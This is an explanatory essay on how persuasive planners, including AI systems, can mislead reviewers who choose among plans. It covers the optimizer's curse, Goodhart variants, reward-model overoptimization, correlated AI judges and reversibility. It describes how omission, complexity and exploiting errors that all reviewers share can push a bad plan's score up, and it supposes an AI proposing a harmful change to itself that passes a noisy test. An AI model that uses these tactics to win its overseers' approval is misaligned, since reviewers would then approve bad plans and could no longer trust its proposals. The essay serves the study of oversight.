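# Which properties of a plan let a persuasive planner mislead the reviewers who choose it

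## The planner, the reviewer and six properties of a plan

Plan review is the practice of judging a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. Research funders review grant applications, city councils review building schemes, and companies review budgets. Reviewers approve a plan or pick it over its rivals months or years before its consequences arrive, so they have only the text and what they already know to judge it by. A planner who gains from approval can therefore improve the plan or merely make it look better. How much better a plan can look than it is depends in part on what kind of plan it is. Six properties may make a difference: whether the plan breaks into steps that a reviewer can check, whether anyone can undo it, how much it relies on facts missing from the text, how long it is, how new it is to the reviewer, and whether its consequences fall outside the reviewer's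 field.

### Who proposes, who selects and who acts

Grant panels are a familiar example. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, review applications at two levels, according to their training slides for reviewers (NIH, 2025). A group of experts scores each application for scientific merit, and an advisory council then looks over the results and recommends what to fund. The experts consider whether the project should go ahead, whether the applicants can do it well, and whether they have the skills and resources. They must "evaluate the application as it is presented", without trying to improve or redesign it. NIH also tell them to ignore minor technical details and not to expect detailed plans for every possible obstacle. This is sensible advice for busy people, but it means that the experts are scoring a document, and that they don't see some of what will decide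 whether the project succeeds.

Eric Drexler proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems, called the open agency model. In an open agency, generative models (systems that produce varied outputs in response to a prompt) write many different proposals, and separate critics help people choose among them. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a single powerful agent that plans internally, perhaps in secret, and then acts on its plans. He has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and grants that a single agent may do perfectly well at driving a car or playing a board game.

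Drexler's open agency model describes roles, and one large AI model could fill several of them. He asks for diverse and independent critics, but nothing in the roles stops a developer from using the same AI model to write a plan and to score it. Part of the appeal is that plans are written as text that people may be able to read, and Drexler adds in a note that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". A reviewer who follows that rule rewards good explanation, but a bad plan can be well explained. Since an open agency discards most of its proposals, what the reviewer rewards has a large effect on which plans survive.

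AI systems are starting to act as both planner and reviewer in grant funding, and funders disagree about how far to let them. The European Research Council's guidance, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026), forbids reviewers to let an AI system assess a proposal or to read an AI summary instead of the full text. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the organisers of a British cybersecurity funding call used AI to reject half of the applications before any person had read them. After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to look at all the applications again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). UK Research and Innovation, the national funder, is going more slowly and plans a trial on past applications to compare an AI's conclusions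 with the panels' decisions (UKRI, 2026).

### Value, overestimate and exploitability

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an ageing computer system to a new one. A committee of the hospital's computing staff must choose between an outside vendor's plan and an in-house team's plan.

The *value* of a plan is how good its consequences are, by the standard the reviewer would apply if fully informed. Since the standard is the reviewer's own, a quarrel between the committee and the nurses over what the hospital ought to want does not count as an error here. A mistaken belief about what the plan will do to the hospital does. The *overestimate* is the reviewer's estimate of the approved plan minus that plan's value. *Exploitability* is how much the overestimate grows when the planner stops writing to inform and starts writing to win approval:

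exploitability = overestimate when the planner writes to win − overestimate when the planner writes to inform

Put some numbers on it, in millions of dollars over five years. The vendor's plan is worth 5 and the in-house plan 7. When both planners write to inform, the committee puts the vendor's plan at 6 and the in-house plan at 8. It approves the in-house plan and overestimates it by 1. Now let the vendor write to win. It moves the risks to an appendix and rounds the savings upward, and the committee's estimate of its plan climbs to 9. The committee approves the vendor's plan, with an overestimate of 9 − 5 = 4, so exploitability is 4 − 1 = 3. (Anyone measuring this would want an average over many choices, as a single one may turn on luck.)

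The hospital's loss is a separate number, 2, because it chose a plan worth 5 over one worth 7. The earlier overestimate of 1 caused no loss, because the in-house plan was the better of the two. If the vendor's plan had been worse than keeping the old computers, it would have been a *false positive*, a bad plan that the reviewer accepts.

The vendor can also alter the plan itself. Suppose it drops a costly month in which both systems were to run side by side. The committee sees the lower price but may not see the higher risk. Exploitability covers changes like this as well as changes in wording.

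### Selection pressure, and persuasion without intent

*Selection pressure* is how strongly the reviewer's score filters the plans. It grows with the number of candidates, so picking the best-looking of two hundred plans applies more pressure than picking the best-looking of two. AI makes it easy to produce many candidates. In the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, NIH reported that some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, some of which may have been produced by AI tools. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) limits each investigator to six applications per year and says NIH will not consider any that AI has substantially written. NIH's stated concerns were originality and the strain on reviewers, but a cap on applications also limits selection pressure.

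Training is the other source of pressure. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system produces an output, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody can write down a scoring rule for a good plan or a helpful answer, as a programmer can for a board game, so developers commonly learn the score from people's choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the procedure into two parts. First, annotators mark which of two answers to the same query they prefer, and developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer. The developers then train the original system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

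The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the number *r*(A) and answer B the number *r*(B), then the probability that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal numbers mean even odds. A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the original system, which limits how far training can raise the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, to filter training data or to keep the best of several outputs. In all these uses the reward model is a reviewer. If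 the annotators compared plans before anyone had carried them out, it has learned which plans people approve of.

An *AI judge* is a language model that does similar work from written instructions, evaluating the outputs of other models or its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three common formats: the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10; it picks the better of two; or it scores a response against a reference answer. A plan that nobody has tried seldom has a reference answer, which leaves the first two formats, and both rest on the judge's own impression. Developers use such judges to decide which of several candidates to return, to filter preference data and to supply the reward in training, according to *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026).

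A planner can mislead reviewers without anyone wanting to deceive them. Imagine that the hospital has a language model draft twenty migration plans. By chance, only ten mention an awkward link to the pharmacy's software. The other ten read more smoothly, and the committee can't see the problem in them, so it scores them higher and chooses one. If the developers then train the model on scores like these, it will leave out such links more often, again without any intent to deceive. A planner "writes to win", in the sense that exploitability requires, whenever approval has shaped what it writes, whether through ambition or through training. Researchers have run several experiments to test how strongly training has this effect.

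### What a property can change

A property of a plan can matter in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A property of a plan can change how far the reviewer's estimates scatter above and below the plan's value, even when the planner writes to inform. It can change the planner's power to steer the reviewer's error, which exploitability measures. It can also change how much harm the error does once the reviewer has approved the plan.

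The size of a reviewer's error is separate from the planner's ability to steer it. If the migration's success depends on how many nurses fall ill next winter, the committee may misjudge the plan badly, but the vendor knows no more about next winter than the committee does and cannot push the estimate in a chosen direction. The error may still do harm, because a reviewer who picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. An error can also be small until a planner exploits it. Suppose every vendor has for years listed the other software its system depends on, and the committee has come to read a short list as a sign of a simple job. Its estimates are accurate until a vendor begins to leave things off the list, and then they are wrong in that vendor's favor. A record of accurate reviewing under honest planners is therefore weak evidence of how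 accurate reviewers will be when planners write to win.

The harm from a mistake differs from both, because a committee can be badly wrong about a plan and do little harm if the hospital notices within a week and goes back to the old system.

### One plan in two versions

The six properties are easiest to see in two versions of the hospital's plan, both of them invented.

| Property | Easy to review | Hard to review |
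|---|---|---|
| Checkable steps | Eight stages, each with a test and a pass mark | One overnight switch, with a promise of "full readiness" |
| Reversibility | The old system runs alongside for 60 days and receives every new entry | The hospital shuts the old system down on the first night |
| Unstated context | The text names the link to the pharmacy system and who will rebuild it | The same link exists, and the text has no mention of it |
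| Length | 12 pages | 180 pages |
| Novelty to the reviewer | A conversion tool that the committee has already used for laboratory records | A language model that turns doctors' free-text notes into coded entries |
| Consequences outside the reviewer's field | Billing stays on its present software | The new system also produces the bills |

A *checkable step* is a part of the plan that the reviewer can judge right or wrong without judging the whole. Real migrations include many such steps. Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center (TTUHSC) scheduled separate periods for testing the interfaces between systems, the full-scale conversion of records, the mapped records and the billing charges. A committee reading such a schedule in advance can tell whether a necessary test is missing or comes too late to be useful, though not whether the tests will pass. Checkable steps should reduce the committee's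 error, and they give a planner fewer vague passages to exploit. However, the planner still decides where one step ends and the next begins, and a fault can lie between steps.

*Reversibility* is whether people can undo the plan's effects, at what cost and until when. *Transitions from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Huang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020), a review of hospitals that changed systems, puts the upkeep of an old system at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Many hospitals pay that only to look up old records. They can't simply switch back, because once staff enter new prescriptions only in the new system, the old one is out of date by the evening. Being able to switch back mainly reduces the harm from choosing a bad plan. It also shrinks the committee's overestimate of the plan, because a bad plan is worth more if the hospital can cut it short, but it doesn't improve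 the committee's judgement. A planner can also oversell how reversible a plan is.

*Unstated context* consists of the facts or assumptions that a plan's success depends on but its text leaves out. The pharmacy link has a real counterpart. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been replacing its records system one site at a time. Its inspector general's report, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*, found that a coding error had sent wrong medication and allergy data from sites on the new system to sites still on the old one. The department and its contractor Oracle had not tested whether the data were accurate after transmission, according to FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*. A reviewer reading a plan for one hospital has little reason to ask about patients at another.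 Unstated context can also be an assumption about what people will do. Huang and colleagues describe managers who agreed not to transfer patients' allergy lists and asked clinicians to go through allergies with each patient afterwards. The plan depended on clinicians doing so, and for many patients they never did. Omission is probably the planner's simplest way to steer reviewers, since they cannot mark a plan down for a statement it doesn't contain.

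*Length* could help or hurt reviewers. A longer plan can hold more of the facts a reviewer needs, which reduces error. But a reviewer with one evening to read it will give each page less attention, and a planner who knows this can put the awkward paragraph on page 140. A long plan can also be incomplete, as in the hard version, which has 180 pages but no pharmacy link.

*Novelty to the reviewer* is how much a plan differs from those whose outcomes the reviewer has seen. One health system in Huang and colleagues' review replaced its home-grown software with a commercial product, and its warnings about dangerous drug combinations became much less effective. The old software had shown each warning as the doctor entered the order and required a response. The new product showed all the warnings together when the doctor signed the orders, and the doctor could dismiss them all at once. A committee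 that knew only the old software would read "drug interaction warnings included" and picture the warnings it knew. Whether novelty also helps the planner depends on whether the plan is new to the planner too. A vendor on its twentieth migration knows where such plans go wrong, while the committee may be reading its first. If the technique is new to both, the committee may make a large error that the vendor has little power to steer, although selection among many drafts could still exploit it.

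*Consequences outside the reviewer's field* are a different problem, because somebody else could judge them. Computing staff may follow every technical step of the migration without knowing whether insurers will accept the new bills. TTUHSC set aside twelve weeks for testing charges. Billing failures can be serious. Wednesday Journal (2026) reported that when West Suburban Medical Center, near Chicago, stopped treating patients in March 2026, its chief executive blamed the electronic billing and records system for a 90 per cent loss of revenue. He was responsible for the hospital and may have had an interest in blaming the system. A later report in Wednesday Journal (2026) described government audits, completed the month before the hospital stopped treating patients, that had found many other administrative and patient-care problems. The hospital in the example can address this problem fairly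 easily by having the finance director read the plan as well, but that would not help with a technique that is new to everyone.

The hard version of the plan has all six properties at once, as difficult real plans often do. If the committee approves it and later regrets the decision, the members can't tell from the outcome alone which property was responsible. Finding out would require showing reviewers versions of the plan that differ in only one row of the table, each written once to inform them and once to win their approval.

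## How choosing the best-looking plan turns errors into losses

Reviewers can be right on average about the plans they read and still overestimate the one they approve. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every estimate reflects both the plan's merit and some random error. The plan with the highest estimate usually has an error in its favor, which raises its estimate without improving its results.

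When a reviewer estimates the value of three equally good plans, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The effect shrinks as the plans grow further apart in value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the overestimate at 0.54 when neighbouring plans differ by 1, and at 0.07 when they differ by 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for a difference of 1, so the effect shrinks more slowly than it first reported. The overestimate is therefore small when a committee has one outstanding plan, and larger when it chooses from a shortlist, because the obviously weak plans have been removed and the rest are close together.

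### How large the overestimate is

Suppose a plan's score is its value plus an error that is independent of the value. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and the variance is 1 for values and s² for errors. A reviewer's typical error is half the typical difference between a plan's value and the average when s = 0.5, and twice that difference when s = 2.

Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Scores have variance 1 + s², so the top score of n plans averages m√(1 + s²). Value makes up a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance of scores, and on average it makes up the same share of any particular score. Multiplying the top score by that share gives the value of the approved plan, and the rest of the score is error:

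expected value = m / √(1 + s²)

expected overestimate = m·s² / √(1 + s²)

When a reviewer with s = 0.5 chooses among ten plans, the approved plan is worth 1.38 on average and the reviewer overestimates it by 0.34. With a less accurate reviewer, at s = 2, the approved plan is worth 0.69 and the overestimate is 2.75. The less accurate reviewer therefore gives the winner an average score of 3.44, compared with 1.72 from the more accurate one, even though the plan is worth half as much. A reviewer who made no errors would choose a plan worth 1.54, so errors reduce the value of the approved plan by 0.16 at s = 0.5 and by 0.85 at s = 2. For comparison, the best AI model tested in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had an accuracy equivalent to an s of about 1.

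The overestimate is s² times the winner's true value, however many plans there are. If the careless reviewer sees a hundred plans instead of ten, the winner's true value rises from 0.69 to 1.12 and the overestimate from 2.75 to 4.49. Extra candidates still help in this model, but they raise the winner's apparent value far more than its true value. A cap on applications, like the NIH's, would reduce the overestimate but also somewhat reduce the value the funder gets.

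Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same overestimate for any evaluator who picks the best of several items, and shows that bidders at auctions face a closely related one. It also arises when a reviewer judges a single plan against a fixed bar, because plans with favourable errors are more likely to pass. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case in which an AI system proposes a change to itself that would do harm of size 1, and a test measures the effect with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The change looks like an improvement only when the error exceeds 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53. A change that passes the test therefore appears, on average, to be a gain of about 0.5 when it is actually a loss of 1.

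### Properties that make scores less accurate

Unstated context, novelty and consequences outside the reviewer's field plausibly raise s even when planners write to inform. Steps that reviewers can check should lower s, and length could raise or lower it. Reversibility changes the plans' values rather than the errors.

These properties do the most damage when the competing plans differ in them. Suppose five of the ten plans are easy to review (s = 0.5) and five are hard (s = 2), with both kinds equally good on average. The hard plans' scores spread twice as widely, so a reviewer who picks the highest score will choose a hard plan about 78 per cent of the time, even if the reviewer doesn't prefer hard plans.

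Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this model, that means multiplying each score by 1/(1 + s²). If every plan has the same s, the ranking stays the same, and the plan with the highest score is still the best bet. But the reviewer now expects what the plan will deliver on average, and may see that even the top plan is worse than doing nothing. If s differs between plans, the ranking can change. A hard plan's score of 3 shrinks to 0.6, while an easy plan's score of 1.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the reviewer should approve the easy plan.

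### When planners push their own scores

The adjustment assumes that errors fall at random. A planner who writes to win chooses where some of them fall.

In the earlier example with ten plans and an accurate reviewer (s = 0.5), suppose that five of the planners now write to win, and each adds 3 to its own score by wording and omission. One of those five wins more than 99% of the time. The reviewer is in effect choosing among only five plans, so the approved plan's average value falls from 1.38 to 1.04. The overestimate rises from 0.34 to about 3.26, which makes exploitability about 2.9.

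Discounting every score equally doesn't fix this. The same five plans still rank highest whether the reviewer multiplies all ten scores by 0.8 (the right factor for s = 0.5) or subtracts 1.5 (the average push). If all ten planners had added 3, subtracting 3 would have undone the push. The harm comes from uneven pushing, so to undo it the reviewer must know how much each plan gained. That depends on the plan's properties, since a planner can push a score further where the text is vague or the reviewer can't check it.

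The losses are larger if weak plans get the biggest push. This is plausible because a planner with an excellent plan can often win by describing it accurately. Suppose that each planner's push rises by 1.5 for every point by which its plan's value falls. Weaker plans then tend to look better than stronger ones, and the best-looking of ten plans has an expected value of −1.09, well below that of a plan picked at random. With a hundred candidates, it is −1.77. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that an accurate record with honest planners does not limit how much harm dishonest ones can do.

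A planner can also make its own selection before the reviewer sees anything, by trying many small changes and submitting the version that looks best. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models an author who does this with a scientific paper. The gains follow a power law, so most changes gain the author almost nothing but a few gain a great deal. If the exponent is 3 and the smallest gain is 1, the median gain from the best of ten changes is about 2.5, and from the best of a thousand about 11. A person would rarely try a thousand versions of a plan, but a language model can do so easily if it has some way to predict the reviewer's score.

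### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, all of which can occur in plan review.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to overcome, using Bayesian reasoning. These views are compatible because discounting the score corrects what the reviewer expects but can't bring back the better plan that the error hid.

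In *extremal* Goodhart, the plan with the best score lies outside the range in which the score worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their designers allowed for. Similarly, a hospital committee may have learned from migrations of ten to twenty weeks that shorter schedules save money. If a vendor then offers a two-week migration, the committee's rule gives that plan the highest score, but the rule no longer holds for a schedule that short. The chosen plan is therefore unfamiliar to the reviewer partly because of how it was selected. The more candidates there are, the further the top-scoring one is likely to be from anything the reviewer has seen.

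*Causal* Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Reviewers could make the same mistake by favoring plans with long risk sections or detailed timetables.

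*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party who knows what the reviewer rewards and acts on that knowledge, as the five pushing planners did. According to the 2022 study, its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the trends it measured might not hold for models that are. Trends from that period are therefore a poor guide to planners that can reason about their reviewers.

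### Rare but very large errors

With honest planners and normally distributed errors, a larger pool of plans has so far always meant a better winner. That result depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a normal distribution, an error five or six times the usual size almost never occurs, whereas a *heavy-tailed* distribution produces mostly small errors and occasionally an enormous one, such as a misplaced decimal point in a savings forecast.

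Suppose s is 0.5, but one plan in a hundred also contains a slip that adds 20 to its score. The best-looking of ten plans is worth 1.25 on average, and the best-looking of thirty is worth 1.37. With a hundred plans, the average drops to 0.98, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one plan contains the slip, and a plan with the slip always looks best.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selection can stop working when errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the reviewer raises the bar, the average value of the plans that clear it returns to the average of all plans, so in the limit selection does no better than picking at random. This happens because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extraordinary error than from extraordinary merit. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and value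 has no upper limit, raising the bar increases the average value without limit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) cover the intermediate cases in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that value has a ceiling. With normal errors, adding candidates keeps bringing the winner's value closer to the ceiling. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the gains level off. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's value eventually falls back to the average. In their simulations of up to 512 candidates, value clearly rose and then fell with the heaviest tails, but it was still rising at 512 in a milder heavy-tailed case because the turning point lay further out. So a reviewer whose choices have improved with every increase up to fifty candidates cannot assume that they will be better still with five hundred.

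Their most relevant result for plan review is that if the worst plans have the most erratic scores, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring plan worse than a random one. Bad plans that leave out their context or lie far from the reviewer's experience fit this description. The problem may also be hard to detect, since in one simulated failure the reviewer still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83 per cent of the time.

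Two studies give some evidence of how often such failures happen with AI reviewers. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two fairly small reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that errors are probably not independent of value, and that later sources of reward could have heavier tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with verifiable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One reward model picked correct programs most often when it chose between two, and about six percentage points less often when it chose among 32. For three others, correctness fell with every increase in the number of candidates. A checkable step helps only if the reviewer checks it, and these reward models read the programs without running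 them.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training, the penalty for drifting far from the original system. Developers usually measure drift by the KL divergence, which compares how probable the old and new systems make each output. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift by this measure and no gain in value, because very rare but wildly overrated outputs are enough to raise the reward. According to a note on the earlier blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, later work by Cassidy Laidlaw bounds the error by using the chi-squared divergence instead. Picking the best of n outputs seems less vulnerable than training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that it avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of tails that excludes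 power laws.

A simpler defence is to cap the scores. If no plan can score above 10, no error can add 20 points. The drawback is that good and bad plans may tie at the maximum. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90. A judge that gives all four the top score is in effect choosing at random, so the quality of its choice averages 0.74. Such a judge can still look accurate across a whole dataset, because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. The s that matters to a committee is the s among the plans competing for the same approval.

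### What more reviewers add

A committee can reduce its errors by averaging several people's scores. If each reviewer's error has variance s², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, then the average of k reviewers has error variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The reviewers share a part r of the error, and a part 1 − r belongs to each of them separately. Averaging divides only the separate part by k. For ten plans and reviewers with s = 2, this gives:

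| Reviewers | Correlation of errors | Error variance | Value of approved plan | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.00 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 0.89 | 1.79 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding ninety-five reviewers raises the value of the approved plan by about 0.05. But it removes nearly all of the random disagreement, so the committee becomes more confident without being much more accurate.

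AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset.

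Stronger models don't necessarily help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers. The three were right more than nine times in ten, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. Even so, a majority vote of the three strong judges alone was slightly more accurate than one of the mixed panel of eleven, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5. Reviewers who make different mistakes are useful only if they don't make too many. Neither study used plans, so the correlations could be higher or lower there.

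A committee can't detect the errors its members share by measuring how much they disagree, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If a plan's true value were 2 points lower and every reviewer's error were 2 points higher, all the scores would stay the same. Only outside evidence, such as a test or an outcome, can tell the two cases apart.

A planner who writes to win has good reason to exploit errors that all the reviewers share. A trick that adds 2 to one reviewer's score raises the average of five by 0.4, while a trick that works on all five raises it by 2. Leaving context unstated could well work on all five, because they read the same text with the same omission. So could using a technique that is new to all of them. Adding the finance director to the hospital's committee helps with billing because it lowers the correlation between the reviewers'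 errors, which adding five more computing specialists would not do.

### What it is worth to be able to go back

All of this concerns choosing the wrong plan. Reversibility affects how much the wrong plan costs.

Economists have studied the related problem of irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry published separate work on it. Someone who waits may learn that the land is more valuable than it seemed and can still preserve it, while someone who has already built can't act on that information. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

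Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the project was built. That assumption doesn't hold for many plans. A hospital, for example, may discover a fault in its new records system only by using it, in which case waiting teaches it nothing. For such plans, the useful option is to start in a way that can be reversed.

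Suppose a plan has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 30 per cent chance of a hidden fault that loses 50. If the hospital can't go back, the plan's expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8

Now suppose that the fault always shows in time and that undoing the plan costs 5 in total. The expected value becomes

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = +5.5

The same plan, with the same fault and the same chance of it, is now worth approving. But if the fault shows in time in only 40 per cent of cases, the result is

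0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 50) = −2.6

To break even, the plan needs the fault to appear while it can still be reversed in about 59 per cent of cases. A committee therefore needs to ask whether the likely faults would appear that soon. Running the old records system for 60 days protects the hospital from a broken pharmacy link that nurses notice in the first week, but not from insurers who begin to refuse bills in the fourth month.

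Review may make this worse. The faults that a committee misses are the ones that are hard to see, and some of them will still be hard to see afterwards. If 70 per cent of all faults show within 60 days, the share could be much lower for faults that survived a careful review.

In the same example, the vendor can win approval without hiding the risk of a fault, by overstating how reversible the plan is. A committee that knew of the 30 per cent risk and thought the plan irreversible would value it at −8 and reject it. If the vendor persuades the committee that faults will always show in time, the estimate rises to +5.5 and the committee approves. If the true chance of catching a fault in time is 40 per cent, the committee has overestimated the plan's value by 8.1.

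Even a sincere promise that a plan is reversible may do harm if it makes reviewers less careful. A busy committee might naturally read a plan less closely when it believes that mistakes are easy to undo. The calculation can't establish whether committees do this, but it can be used to estimate the harm if they do. Suppose that a close reading catches half of the hidden faults before approval, and that the committee rejects those plans. The plan whose fault shows in time in 40 per cent of cases is then worth +2.2. If the committee skips the close reading because the plan is "reversible", the plan's value falls back to −2.6. An entirely irreversible plan that the committee had read closely would have been worth −0.5.

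## Economic models of proposers who choose what a reviewer can see

In the previous calculations, planners could inflate their scores, but most of the plan's properties were fixed. Real planners choose many of those properties. The hospital's vendor decides whether its plan runs to 12 pages or 180, whether to mention the pharmacy link, and which claims to back with evidence. Economists have modelled choices like these since the 1970s, usually with a seller as the planner and a buyer as the reviewer. Most of these models assume a rational buyer who knows what the seller stands to gain and discounts its claims accordingly, so a careful reviewer would also face any problems that remain.

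### Complexity as a choice

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a designer who proposes a product to a consumer. They also apply the model to politicians who propose policies to voters, and it fits a planner and a reviewer just as well. The planner privately chooses whether to make the plan good or bad and whether to make it simpler or more complex, for example by cutting or adding jargon and special cases. The reviewer studies the plan, forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, and then accepts or rejects the plan.

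The reviewer wants to accept only good plans. The planner gains from any acceptance, but more when the plan is bad, perhaps because bad plans are cheaper to produce. Complexity is the probability that the reviewer's impression is wrong. It runs from 0, where the reviewer learns the truth, to ½, where the impression is no better than a coin toss. The planner can influence complexity but not fully control it, because some subjects are hard to follow however clearly the planner writes. The reviewer notices how hard the plan is to follow but can't tell whether the subject or the planner made it hard.

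Suppose the reviewer accepts any plan that seems at least 50 per cent likely to be good. Leaving aside what the reviewer might infer from the complexity itself, the chances of acceptance are:

| Reviewer's belief before reading that the plan is good | Chance that the impression is wrong | Good plan accepted | Bad plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
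| 20% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

An optimistic reviewer, who starts out 80 per cent sure that a plan is good, rejects a simple plan after an unfavourable impression, because the belief falls to 31 per cent. With a more complex plan, the same impression lowers the belief only to 63 per cent, and the reviewer still accepts. Complexity therefore greatly helps a bad plan, but it also helps a good one by removing the one-in-ten risk that the reviewer misreads it and rejects it. For a sceptical reviewer, who starts at 20 per cent, the incentives reverse. A favourable impression of the complex plan raises the belief only to 37 per cent, which isn't enough for the reviewer to accept. Even a planner with a bad plan does better to write simply, because the reviewer may misread the simple plan and accept it.

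When the reviewer's beliefs fall between these extremes, planners simplify good plans and complicate bad ones. Complexity is a warning sign only in that range. If the committee already trusts a vendor, it learns little from a 180-page plan, because that vendor gains from length whether its plan is good or bad. The same length is more worrying from a vendor with a mixed reputation, because a good plan would have gained from clarity. Simplicity doesn't guarantee quality either when the reviewer is known to be suspicious.

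The reviewer's belief has to match how often planners actually offer good plans. If reviewers trusted everyone, planners would offer only bad plans, and the trust would be misplaced. In equilibrium, planners offer a mixture of good and bad plans, except in the case where they offer only bad plans and reviewers reject them all. Asriyan and colleagues then study how the mixture changes with circumstances.

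If the reviewer's alternatives get worse, plans become worse and more complex. A hospital whose old system is about to fail will accept a plan it would otherwise refuse, so planners offer bad plans more often, and bad plans are at least as likely as good ones to be complex. Weak competition has a similar effect, because reviewers who can easily find another planner can be choosy, and planners respond with good, simple plans. Earlier research on obfuscation usually found instead that competition makes firms more obscure, because confused customers compare fewer products. Which result applies to a committee may depend on whether a confusing plan is only harder to judge or also uses up time the committee needed for rival plans. The reviewer in the present model also meets planners one at a time, so the model leaves out the overestimate that comes from picking the highest of many scores.

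A planner whose aims are close enough to the reviewer's may offer plans that are both better and harder to follow. As a planner gains more from good plans, it offers them more often, so the reviewer becomes more trusting, and this encourages the planner to make its plans more complex. Average quality drops for a while when planners begin to complicate good plans too, because complexity is then no longer a sign of a bad plan. Adding a few planners who fully share the reviewer's aims doesn't help at first, because the other planners exploit the extra trust by offering more bad plans. This exactly cancels the benefit until those planners offer only bad plans.

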